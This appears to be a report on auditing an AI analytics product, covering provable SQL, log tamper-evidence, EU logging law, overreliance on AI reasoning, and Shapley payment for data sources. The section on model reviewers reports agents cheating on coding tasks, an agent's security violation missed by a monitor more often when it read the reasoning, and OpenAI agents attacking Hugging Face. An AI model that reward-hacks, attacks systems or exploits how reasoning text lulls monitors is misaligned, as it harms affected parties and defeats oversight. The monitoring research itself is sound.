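*Crate proof_of_sql*, Space and Time's code documentation, describes a verifier and a prover, which is the database. When data arrive, the verifier calculates a commitment, a short code tied to the contents of the table. It keeps the commitment and passes the data to the prover. The prover later runs a query and returns the result with a proof, which the verifier checks against the commitment.

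An older page, Space and Time's *How it works*, explains the simplest case. For a column of numbers d₀, d₁ and so on, the commitment is:

C = d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + …

The g values are public mathematical objects that a computer can easily multiply and add. Suppose the retailer's northern table has one row for garden goods and one for everything else, in units of £100,000. Gross revenue is 31 and 77, and returned goods are 2 and 5. The two commitments are 31g₀ + 77g₁ and 2g₀ + 5g₁. To check net revenue, the verifier subtracts the second commitment from the first, which gives 29g₀ + 72g₁. If the database returns 30 and 72 instead of 29 and 72, the commitment to its result won't match.

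Most queries do more than add and subtract columns. Space and Time's *ZK-Proven SQL Queries* explains that for these, the prover also commits to columns of intermediate values, such as whether each row passed the filter for the northern region. The prover expresses the query's rules as equations that these values must satisfy. The verifier tests the equations at random points, which leaves a false result only a negligible chance of passing. This method is a zero-knowledge proof, which can establish a claim without revealing the data behind it.

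In the software's introductory example, which filters a four-row table, generating the proof took 0.47 seconds and checking it took 0.007 seconds. Space and Time reports times under a second for some queries on more than a million rows. Its documentation lists filters, grouping, sums and counts as supported and multi-table queries as planned, although one of its benchmarks is a simple join. The director's weather query joins two tables, so the retailer would need to confirm that the software can handle it. According to the documentation, security audits are still in progress.

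In November, the company launched a version for private business data. *Space and Time Launches AI Data Verification Platform* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that customers can run Space and Time Enterprise on their own servers and share provable results with auditors and AI agents. The product works with Google's BigQuery and doesn't require a blockchain. An auditor could use it to confirm the retailer's revenue total without seeing individual sales.

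The company's chief executive, Nate Holiday, points out that proving a calculation does not prove that its inputs are true. A retailer could also alter the table before making its own commitment, so the auditor should hold a commitment made before anyone had a reason to cheat.

The proof covers only the submitted query, so like a rerun, it can't show that the query used the right definition of revenue or that the weather caused the fall. It also doesn't guarantee privacy. A profile by Ethereum IPTF describes integrity as the core guarantee and says privacy depends on what a firm stores and what the results reveal. For example, if only one customer bought a product, a provably correct total for that product reveals what the customer spent.

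Attested hardware lets an outsider check which code ran. The processor runs a program in protected memory and signs a hash of the program's code with a key built into the chip. This works for almost any program, including a language model, and usually slows it far less than a cryptographic proof would. But the guarantee is weaker, because the outsider has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. Like Proof of SQL, attestation can't show that the input was true.

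### What an ordinary product log guarantees

Snowflake's log of agent activity relies on access controls. Nobody can edit an entry, but some administrators can delete entries. Snowflake's *AI_OBSERVABILITY_EVENTS table* describes deletion as a way to manage how long the company keeps its records. These controls protect the log adequately from a careless analyst, but much less from an administrator who wants to remove an embarrassing run.

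The log can also be incomplete without any wrongdoing. Snowflake delivers these records on a "best-effort" basis, so one can arrive late or not at all, and it tells customers to take spending totals from other sources. If the retailer's trail contains no query on store openings, the agent may never have run one, the record of it may never have reached the log, or an administrator may have deleted it. A hash chain would expose the deletion but not a step that never reached the log. The database's own query history is a useful second record.

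Privileges determine how much of a record a reader can see. Snowflake's *Account Privilege READ UNREDACTED AI OBSERVABILITY EVENTS TABLE* describes a privilege introduced in April 2026 and switched off by default. Without it, someone monitoring an agent can see the model's name, the tools it called, and its speed and token counts, but not the conversation or the tools' inputs and outputs. They could tell that the agent had queried the database, but not whether it had asked for gross or net revenue. The stored record is unchanged, so a reader with the privilege can still see the full text. But when an agent belongs to another company's app, Snowflake removes details of how the app works before writing the record, so no privilege can reveal them.

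Even the labels on old entries can change. A firm can name a version of its agent "production", for example. If it later moves that name to a different version, the monitoring screen relabels existing entries to match. An auditor should therefore note the version number rather than rely on the name.

### Complete records and personal data

A complete trail holds a lot of personal information, including who asked what and any customer records that the queries returned. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can often ask a company to erase data about them, with exceptions such as when another law requires the company to keep the record. Companies also should not keep personal data longer than they need it. But deleting an entry from a simple hash chain would make the log look as though someone had tampered with it.

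A company can store the content separately and put only its hash in the chain. It can then delete a customer's details, and the chain will still pass verification and show that an entry once existed. The software should add a long random number to the content before hashing it, and delete that number along with the content. Otherwise, someone could guess short entries, such as a name or a salary, by hashing every likely value until one matched. Even then, the remaining hash or the details around it may count as personal data if someone can link them to a person.

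*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) divides records in a similar way. The system sends pieces of a model's reasoning to separate auditors and records their votes on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed to resist changes. It stores the reasoning itself off the blockchain, on IPFS, a network where other computers may keep copies, so a company using TRUST could not be sure of honouring a deletion request. Splitting the reasoning is meant mainly to protect the model developer's secrets, and an auditor would still see a customer's name if it appeared in their piece.

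### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the uses covered. An analytics product that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers would normally count as high-risk, although the Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks and do not profile people. The director's question about regional revenue falls outside these categories. If the retailer used the same product to decide which northern staff to dismiss, the product could become high-risk. The retailer could then take on the legal duties of the provider, the company that puts the product on the market.

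The main logging rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The rule sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance notes, wrongly presents this list as a minimum for high-risk systems in general. The appliedAI Institute notes that for other uses, the contents depend on the system's purpose and risks.

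Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires something different. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* specifically mentions data protection law. Companies that use a high-risk system have a similar six-month duty.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

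Under the same regulation, the EU's AI Office can order certain companies to explain their systems and keep any data needed to check compliance. This power mainly applies to products from companies that also develop the underlying model. It could apply to an analytics product that Google builds on Gemini, but generally not to a product built on another company's model. An order could, in principle, cover stored reasoning.

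### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The company that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because this right depends on the high-risk classification, it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

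The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that, under this right, the customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. The explanation has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible.

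If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. A lender that uses a closed model may not have the model's raw reasoning to hand over.

Neither the AI Act's logging rules nor these rights to an explanation require a company to record or disclose a chain of thought. Thousands of words of raw reasoning would probably fail the court's test for the same reason that an algorithm does. A short summary could also fail if it was inaccurate. For example, a lender's product might attribute a refusal to low income when it would have refused the same applicant at any income and accepted them at a different address. That explanation is clear, but it doesn't describe the procedure actually applied. The court suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which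 a lender can test by changing one fact and running the product again.

That approach works even when a model writes little down, although *Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability.

In the United States, the closest counterpart to a tamper-evidence rule applies to securities brokers. Amendments the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022 let brokers keep required electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or in a system that logs every change and deletion with its time and author. The rule covers an AI product's output only when it is a record the broker has to keep, such as a message to a client about a trade. The rule doesn't require a record of the model's reasoning or apply to retailers.

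### An intact record of a misleading explanation

Suppose the retailer adopted every protection described here. An outside service timestamps the trail within seconds of the answer, a proof confirms the 14% fall, and the log records the sentence "Spending fell only in wet weeks, so weather explains the fall." If the conclusion came from the analysts' old instruction, the hash chain preserves an explanation that was misleading when the model wrote it. The protection is still useful, because nobody can rewrite the explanation or remove the instruction unnoticed once the director starts asking questions.

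## What people and automated reviewers gain from reading the trail

An intact trail is useful only if its readers notice when the answer is wrong. The sales director could find the explanation about wet weeks convincing and become more confident in a false conclusion. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Trust is calibrated when it matches how likely the output is to be right, so a reader with calibrated trust accepts most correct answers and rejects most wrong ones.

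A reader can make better judgments overall and still rely too much on the product. Suppose the product answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Without the reasoning, the director accepts 60 of the correct answers and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 70 good judgments. With the reasoning, the director accepts 76 of the correct answers but rejects only 1 of the wrong ones, which makes 77.

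### Experiments with and without the reasoning

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems with an AI chatbot. The problems resembled those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the AI answered five of them correctly. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw a summary of its reasoning beside the answer, and a third saw the full reasoning before the answer.

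| Group | Problems solved (of 10) | Participants' own estimate | Trust in the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full reasoning, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations without improving scores. People given the full reasoning scored about half a standard deviation lower than those given only the answer, yet thought they had done just as well.

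The comparison between summaries and answers alone is fairly easy to interpret because both groups used GPT-5. The result for full reasoning is harder to interpret because that group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and had to press a button to see the answer. These differences, rather than the length of the reasoning, may have lowered the scores. Someone who copied every AI answer would have scored 5, so a score of 5.46 is consistent with heavy copying. In written comments, 35% of the full-reasoning group described the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group.

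Participants who reported more planning, monitoring and evaluation of their thinking overestimated their scores slightly more than others. A firm that asks its staff whether they check the product's reasoning may therefore learn little about whether they catch mistakes.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, directly measured how often people accept wrong answers. They showed high-school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problems themselves. The study had five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong.

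| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures only partly support this. Seeing the full reasoning helped people recognise correct answers, raising acceptance of them by about 15 percentage points, but did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when shown arguments on both sides, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and a difference of seven judgments could easily be chance.

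Participants most often found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning). But a different model wrote that argument after R1 had answered, so it was not a record of R1's reasoning.

### Confident wording and tidy formats

The tone of an explanation can matter as much as its content. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six fact-checking questions each. Every question came with an AI's answer and an explanation that was either sound or flawed. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The AI correctly answered no, but the flawed explanation placed Miami in California. Some explanations ended with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

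Participants accepted 94% of answers with sound explanations and 86% of those with flawed ones. They accepted 96% when the explanation ended confidently and 84% when it ended hesitantly. The closing sentence, which had no bearing on whether the explanation was sound, therefore changed acceptance at least as much as an actual error did. Showing the explanation at once, after a delay or on request made no significant difference, though with only 22 or 23 people per group, the study could have missed a modest effect. The study also provides little evidence about whether people catch wrong answers, since an answer could be correct even when its explanation was flawed, as the one about Miami was.

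Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether people could find mistakes in a model's reasoning. They showed 50 people recruited through university classes reasoning in six formats, with errors inserted into some of the texts. Participants located the error 95.5% of the time in ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but only 57.1% of the time when the model wrote a plan first and then carried it out. The planned format also produced more false alarms on error-free reasoning, 19.2% against 7.7%.

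Lim and colleagues stress, on weak evidence, that people preferred the format that served them worse. Thirteen people chose the planned format as their favourite, and 11 chose the step-by-step one. The difference in false alarms is also only about three judgments. The difference in finding errors is much larger, but each format came from a different prompt, so length and wording varied too.

### What analysts check

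Analysts can check the data as well as the explanation. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2024), Gu and colleagues watched 22 analysts check AI-generated work using explanations, code, charts and tables. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) summarises the analysts' checks as asking what the code does and whether the resulting data make sense. More experienced analysts were more likely to form an expectation about the data and then test it.

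When something looked inconsistent, analysts often turned from the procedure to the data, according to *A Review on Large Language Models for Visual Analytics* (2025). However, the researchers had set the goals, and analysts might check their own projects differently. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) reports that people comfortable with code read it directly, while others preferred explanations or went back to the original data.

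Only one of the 18 data visualisation practitioners in *Vibe Analysis* (2026) described asking the model to explain its work. Eight said they looked for visible errors, five spot-checked values, and five checked statistics such as the minimum and maximum. Four ran the code and two read through it.

Readers of reasoning text look for different things. Participants in Sun and colleagues' study said they checked whether the AI had left out relevant factors and whether its reasoning matched its answer. In the retailer's case, each check could reveal a different fault.

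| Material | Typical check | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Omitted factors, contradictions | The product never considered a competitor | The unmentioned influence of the analysts' instruction |
| SQL | Whether the query fits the question | The total is gross revenue, not net | Missing sales records |
| Data | Totals, ranges, a few individual rows | The total differs from the firm's accounts | Whether the weather caused the fall |

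Many business users struggle with these checks. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed marketing and sales professionals AI analyses of marketing data, explained in ordinary language. They repeatedly warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and asked them to find some, but participants still frequently missed critical flaws, including many that required no technical knowledge to spot. Separating the analysis into clear steps and offering alternatives to each decision helped, though participants often had trouble reasoning through them.

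Knowing SQL does not solve the problem either. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) compared trained users who wrote their own queries with others who had help from a language model. The group with the model spent more of their effort on checking but submitted less accurate queries. The researchers didn't plant errors in the generated SQL, so the study cannot show whether this group was worse at noticing mistakes or had more to find.

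### ReasonDiag

Software can direct a reader to suspicious steps. ReasonDiag, built by Chen and colleagues, splits a chain of thought into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each one depends on. It looks up factual claims on the web. For logical steps, a language model translates the sentences into formulas, and a solver program checks whether the conclusion follows from its premises.

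The display marks suspected errors in red and draws arcs to the later steps that rely on them. A step that looks correct but depends on an error gets a red outline. One tester used these links to investigate an answer about a baseball player's 1977 season. The model had first recalled a statistic with the words "but I'm not sure", then treated it as established in later steps without finding new evidence.

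Chen and colleagues tested the error detector on 13 chains of thought containing 1,171 checkable sentences. It found about 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. At those rates, a text with ten errors would produce about 26 flags, about eight of them correct. When asked directly whether each sentence was wrong, GPT-5 found fewer errors (66%) but raised fewer false alarms (43% of its flags were correct). Chen and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because a reader can dismiss a bad flag more easily than search a long text for a missed error.

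Sixteen people then tried the full tool and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. Those ratings don't show that the tool improves error detection, because no comparison group worked from plain text.

The tool would probably flag the retailer's step from "Spending fell only in wet weeks" to "weather explains the fall", since the conclusion doesn't follow. It would also flag the firm's revenue figures, because it treats a factual claim as an error when it finds no source on the web. An analytics company would have to connect the fact-checker to the query results instead of the web. Even then, the tool could not flag an influence that the model never wrote down. It also needs the raw reasoning, which suppliers of closed models withhold.

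### When the reviewer is another model

Few firms have enough staff to read every trail. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual alternative, in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text it used to plan them. In OpenAI's tests of monitorability, reading the reasoning helped in almost every setting, but a late 2026 result was the opposite.

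In a simulated security exercise run by the institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. According to Exame (2026), the reviewer missed the violation in 19% of the records when it saw only the actions, and in 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or a reason for the difference.

The institute warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. It says its evaluations were less effective because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. But the same model reviewed the same agent in both conditions, so a shared blind spot explains the increase only if it affects how the model judges the reasoning text itself. For example, a model might rate arguments as unusually convincing when they resemble its own.

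In other cases the reasoning has been very valuable. In tests from March 2025, OpenAI found that a reviewer caught far more cheating on coding tasks when it could read the agent's reasoning, which often included remarks such as "Let's hack". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an outside investigation into a 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026) quotes him as writing that the work would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts.

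Reasoning helps a reviewer when it contains evidence that the actions lack. "Let's hack" reveals an intention that might otherwise be hidden in thousands of lines of code. But reasoning can mislead when it offers an innocent explanation for actions that already look suspicious. A reviewer with only the retailer's queries might notice that none examined competitors. After reading that "weather explains the fall", the same reviewer might consider the matter settled. Investigators like Greenblatt are less exposed to this risk because they already know that something went wrong.

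An analytics company could therefore run two reviews, one of the queries and results alone and one that also includes the reasoning, and send the answer to a person if either review finds a problem. In the simulation, combining the two sets of flags would have kept the miss rate at or below 19%, but it might also have raised more false alarms.

### What to put on the director's screen

The product should show checkable evidence beside the answer. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* proposes keeping the generated query visible until research shows that users' confidence in it matches its accuracy. A director who doesn't read SQL also needs a plain label such as "revenue before returns" and a total to compare with the firm's accounts.

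A reasoning summary can stay hidden until the director asks for it, since summaries raised trust without improving performance. Auditors should still have access to the full text. The product should not display the model's statements of confidence unless the firm has measured how often such statements are right.

Palod and colleagues' results give some support for also showing a case against the answer. For the director, this could be one line: "The product had no data on competitors' store openings."

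Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking users for their own reasoning before showing them the AI's. The evidence for this is weak, because they hid the answer behind a button to make users reason first, and the group with the button scored lowest. If the retailer tries this, the software should not include the director's guess in the model's input, because it would act as a hint.

The retailer can plant errors to test whether its display of the reasoning helps managers catch them. It could take 20 old questions, alter half the answers (for example, by replacing net revenue with gross), and have one group of managers review them with the reasoning and another without it. It could then compare how many wrong answers each group accepts, which a satisfaction survey cannot measure.

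## How payment for a query could be divided among its sources

The retrieval log shows that the product read data from A, B and C before it answered the director's question. Suppose the retailer has agreed to pay 90p for the outside data behind each such answer. Dividing the 90p also requires a value function, which gives the worth of the answer the product could produce from each combination of sources.

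With spending figures from A or B, the director would learn that customers across the region bought fewer garden goods, which might be worth 60p. Adding C's rainfall records would show that spending fell only in the wet weeks, which might raise the value to 90p. C's records are still worth nothing on their own.

| Sources available | Value of the answer |
|---|---|
| A, B, or both | 60p |
| C alone | 0p |
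| C with A, B, or both | 90p |

The retailer could estimate these values by rerunning the product with each combination and scoring the answers, but it can't determine by experiment what the scores should reward. The scores here reward what the director learns from the data, so they would stay the same even if a competitor turned out to have caused the fall in revenue. In that case, a retailer that cared only about finding the true cause might consider all of these answers worthless.

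### Leave-one-out credit and the Shapley value

The simplest rule, leave-one-out, pays each source the value that would be lost without it. A and B each get 0p, since either can replace the other. C gets 30p, because removing it lowers the value from 90p to 60p. The other 60p goes unpaid. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), which proposes a market for data used in machine learning, rejects leave-one-out because it undervalues sellers whose data overlap.

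The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, solves this problem by averaging. Suppose the sources are included one at a time, and each is credited with the value it adds. A source's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60p | 0p | 30p |
| A, C, B | 60p | 0p | 30p |
| B, A, C | 0p | 60p | 30p |
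| B, C, A | 0p | 60p | 30p |
| C, A, B | 90p | 0p | 0p |
| C, B, A | 0p | 90p | 0p |
| Average | 35p | 35p | 20p |

The general formula for source i is:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of sources, v is the value function, and the sum covers every combination S that does not include i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which the sources in S, and no others, arrive before i. The second is the value that i then adds. For C, the four terms cover arriving first, after A only, after B only, and after both:

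(1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × 30) + (1/6 × 30) + (1/3 × 30) = 20

Economists often justify the Shapley value by four axioms. The payments add up to the whole value (efficiency). Two sources that add the same amount to every combination get the same payment (symmetry). A source that never adds anything gets nothing (null player). If the retailer adds together the value functions for two questions, each source's payment is the sum of its payments for each question (additivity). The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four.

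The axioms do not factor in the cost of producing the data, a limitation that *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) acknowledges. If C maintained hundreds of rain gauges and A bought its figures cheaply from a card company, A would still get 35p and C would get 20p.

### How the choice of value changes the shares

Reasonable people could choose quite different value functions for the director's question, and the Shapley formula would then give different payments.

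| What has value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partial answer is worth 60p and a full one 90p | 35p | 35p | 20p |
| Only a full answer has any value | 15p | 15p | 60p |
| As in the first row, but B's figures count for nothing because A published them first | 75p | 0p | 15p |

*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, a working paper by Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026), compares similar choices for news. It breaks articles into single facts and comments, records which publishers carried each one, and divides credit for 1,974 answers to search queries about the war between Iran and the United States. One rule splits the credit for each item equally among all the publishers that carried it. Another credits only the first to publish it, and a third credits publishers for completing the answer. The paper proves that each rule is the Shapley value of a different value function.

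Established news organisations received 42% of the credit under the equal split, 46–50% under the first-publication rule and about 50% under the completion rule. Individual publishers' shares changed much more. One broadcaster's share rose from 0.62% under the equal split to 4.70% under the first-publication rule. More than a third of the contributing publishers got nothing under the first-publication rule. That rule also depends on reliable timestamps. One specialised website moved from 95th place to 4th, and Mobius and colleagues suspect that its recorded times were too early.

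The list of sources matters as much as the rule. When Mobius and colleagues counted only the articles retrieved for each query, each cited item had an average of 1.23 publishers, and all the rules gave almost the same result. Across the whole collection, the average was 22.4, so the retrieval log had omitted nearly all of the copying and parallel reporting. The retailer would have the same problem if the product had fetched only A and C. A would then get 75p and C 15p, and B would get nothing, even though its figures would have served just as well.

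### Selling the same data twice

Suppose B's owner also sells a copy of B's data under a second name. The product now reads four sources, three of them with identical spending figures, and the Shapley value of each is 22.5p. B's owner collects 45p instead of 35p, and A's payment falls from 35p to 22.5p, although the director's answer is no better.

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that copying a source once never lowers the seller's total Shapley payment when each source adds less as others join. The retailer's sources don't meet that condition, because C adds nothing alone but adds 30p once A or B is present. Copying still raises a seller's total payment in this case.

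One defence reduces the payment for data that resemble other data on sale. *A Marketplace for Data* multiplies each Shapley value by:

exp(−λ × total similarity to the other sources)

Similarity runs from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for identical data. With λ = ln 2, each identical rival halves a source's payment. Before B made its copy, A and B would each get 17.5p. Afterwards, B's two accounts would get about 5.6p each, so B would lose money by copying. But A's payment would also fall to about 5.6p, and the providers together would receive less than half of the 90p. The paper proves that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out the whole sum and prevent gains from copying, because B's second account looks exactly like a third honest seller.

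Another defence replaces the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, the simple average of what a source adds to every combination of the others. A would get 37.5p, B 37.5p and C 22.5p. Han and colleagues showed that one copy leaves the copier's total Banzhaf payment unchanged and that further copies reduce it. However, Banzhaf payments rarely add up to the sum available, which here is 90p. They total 97.5p before the copy and 82.5p after it. Scaling them to 90p would reward copying again, because the payment to B's owner would rise from about 35p to 41p.

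Neither defence helps much against a seller who has no data of its own. If B had copied A's figures, A's Shapley payment would have fallen from 75p to 35p when B joined, and B would have collected 35p without contributing any new data. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) notes that the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out fail against such copiers, and calls protection against copying an open problem for value functions in general.

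*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes grouping matching data before calculating the payments. The three sets of spending figures would form one group and get 75p, and C would get 15p. The market then has to divide the 75p within the group. Equal shares per account would still give B's owner two-thirds of it, so the market's operator needs to know who owns each account.

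| Rule | B's owner, before and after copying | A, before and after | Total paid after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 35p, 45p | 35p, 22.5p | 90p |
| Shapley with similarity penalty | 17.5p, 11.3p | 17.5p, 5.6p | 39.4p |
| Banzhaf | 37.5p, 37.5p | 37.5p, 18.8p | 82.5p |
| Grouped, equal shares per account | 37.5p, 50p | 37.5p, 25p | 90p |
| Grouped, equal shares per verified owner | 37.5p, 37.5p | 37.5p, 37.5p | 90p |

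Burnat and Davidson tested grouping in a simulated market with eight providers. Under ordinary Shapley payments, a provider that duplicated its data under several names earned 1.74 times its honest payment. Grouping similar examples cut this to 0.96. Grouping did not reduce the gain for a provider that divided its data among three names without duplicating any, which earned 1.60 times its honest payment before grouping and 1.61 times after. Only a version given the true owners' identities brought this down to 1.00.

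C could use the same trick by selling the first and second halves of the quarter's rainfall records through separate accounts. If the comparison needs both halves, C's combined Shapley payment would rise from 20p to 25p, and a search for duplicates would find nothing suspicious.

Grouping can also backfire when the software merges data from unrelated providers. When each group's payment was split equally among its accounts and the false-merge rate was 40%, the dishonest provider in the simulation earned 2.46 times its honest payment, more than with no defence. Splitting the payment according to how much distinct data each account supplied more than halved this effect.

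### The cost of scoring every combination

An exact Shapley calculation for n sources can require the value of all 2ⁿ combinations. Three sources have eight combinations, few enough that the retailer could test them all for a disputed answer, but twenty have more than a million.

Sampling random orders reduces the work. According to *A Marketplace for Data*, the error in every share will stay below ε with probability 1 − δ if the number of sampled orders exceeds:

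n × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 20 sources, an error below 5% of the total payment and 95% confidence, the bound gives about 14,800 orders, each with up to 20 combinations to score. The bound is conservative, and Mobius and colleagues sampled only 200 orders per query. But they could score a combination by looking up which publishers carried which facts, whereas the retailer would have to rerun its product for each combination.

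Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, avoid reruns altogether. Their method has a language model divide the finished answer into key points and score how well each source supports each point, from 0 to 1. The value of a combination S is:

v(S) = Σ wⱼ × (highest support for point j from any source in S)

Here wⱼ is the weight of point j. This form makes the exact Shapley value easy to calculate. If two sources support a point with scores of 0.6 and 0.9, they share the first 0.6 equally and the stronger source gets the extra 0.3. Their credits are therefore 0.3 and 0.6, each multiplied by wⱼ.

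Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions with six candidate sources each. On one set of 100 questions that require two steps of reasoning, its top-ranked sources had an overlap score of 0.88 out of 1 with those that human annotators considered relevant. It used 5.4% of the tokens that the full calculation needed. KernelSHAP, a widely used sampling method, needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality. MaxShapley's ranking of sources agreed strongly with the full calculation on two sets of questions and moderately on the third, where the sources were more confusing.

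These results are better evidence that MaxShapley finds the relevant sources than that it pays them the right amounts. The full calculation is also an imperfect standard because it relies on a language model to grade whole answers. In one case, the grader gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that meant the same thing to human readers.

MaxShapley also cannot represent a source that is useful only in combination. For the director's answer, it might assign 60p to the fall in spending and 30p to the pattern of wet weeks. A and B would split the 60p equally and C would get the other 30p, so each provider would receive 30p. C's share rises from 20p because the formula treats C's rainfall records as worth 30p even without spending figures to compare them with.

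The method measures whether a source supports the answer, not whether the model used it, because it never changes the product's input. A trade article that agrees with the answer would receive payment even if the model had not used it. Context ablation comes closer to measuring use but needs many extra runs.

### Shapley values for database rows

When a database produces the result, the retailer can divide credit by using the query as the value function. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) treats individual rows as the players. It also allows some rows to be held fixed, so that they affect the result without earning credit. The retailer could do this with its own sales table, since it has no reason to pay itself.

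B's payment would depend on how the model happened to write the SQL. The query in the director's trail joined only A's figures to C's, so A and C would each get half the credit and B would get nothing. If the query had pooled A's and B's figures before joining them to C's, C's row for a wet week would get two-thirds of the credit and A's and B's rows one-sixth each, because the result requires C's row but only one of the other two.

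For a simple total, such as northern revenue, each row's Shapley value is its own amount. But *From Database Repairs to Causality in Databases and Beyond* (2023) describes calculating Shapley values as intractable in general, so a large database would often need approximations.

### Prices that buyers cannot evade

Providers could instead set prices for queries. The main risk is arbitrage, in which a buyer gets an expensive answer by buying cheaper ones. Suppose C charges £8 for the number of wet weeks in a quarter and £5 for the full list of weekly rainfall figures. A buyer would buy the list and count the wet weeks instead of paying £8.

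Koutris and colleagues developed the first formal framework for preventing this, according to *The Design of Arbitrage-Free Data Pricing Schemes* (2016). The seller sets prices for a few standard extracts of its data, called views, and the framework derives a price for any other query. That price is the lowest total cost of a set of views from which the buyer could work out the answer (*A Survey on Data Markets*, 2024). If the seller's own prices allow no arbitrage, only one set of prices for all other queries avoids both arbitrage and unnecessary discounts, according to *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021).

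According to *A Survey of Data Pricing for Data Marketplaces* (2023), prices are arbitrage-free when a query that reveals more never costs less and a bundle never costs more than its parts bought separately. If C sells each month's rainfall data for £2, it can charge at most £6 for the quarter.

An analytics product would be difficult for such a system to handle, because one question from a director can trigger many overlapping queries. *Privacy-Aware Data Cleaning-as-a-Service* (2020) recommends prices that account for the buyer's past purchases, so that nobody pays twice for the same data. C would then have to keep a record of what each retailer had bought. Prices can also leak information. If C charged by the number of wet weeks in the result, a buyer could learn that number from the quote without paying.

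If each provider sets its own prices, the retailer has no fixed sum to divide. But A and B would then have to compete, since the product needs only one of them, and the cheaper one would get all the business. Shapley payments would instead give them equal shares.

### Influence functions for training data

The product's answer may also depend on the model's training text, such as an old article about rain and garden centres. The retailer cannot remove that article and rerun the product, because the article's effect is spread through the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Measuring the article's effect directly would require retraining the model without it.

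Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training passage z and an answer q, the score is:

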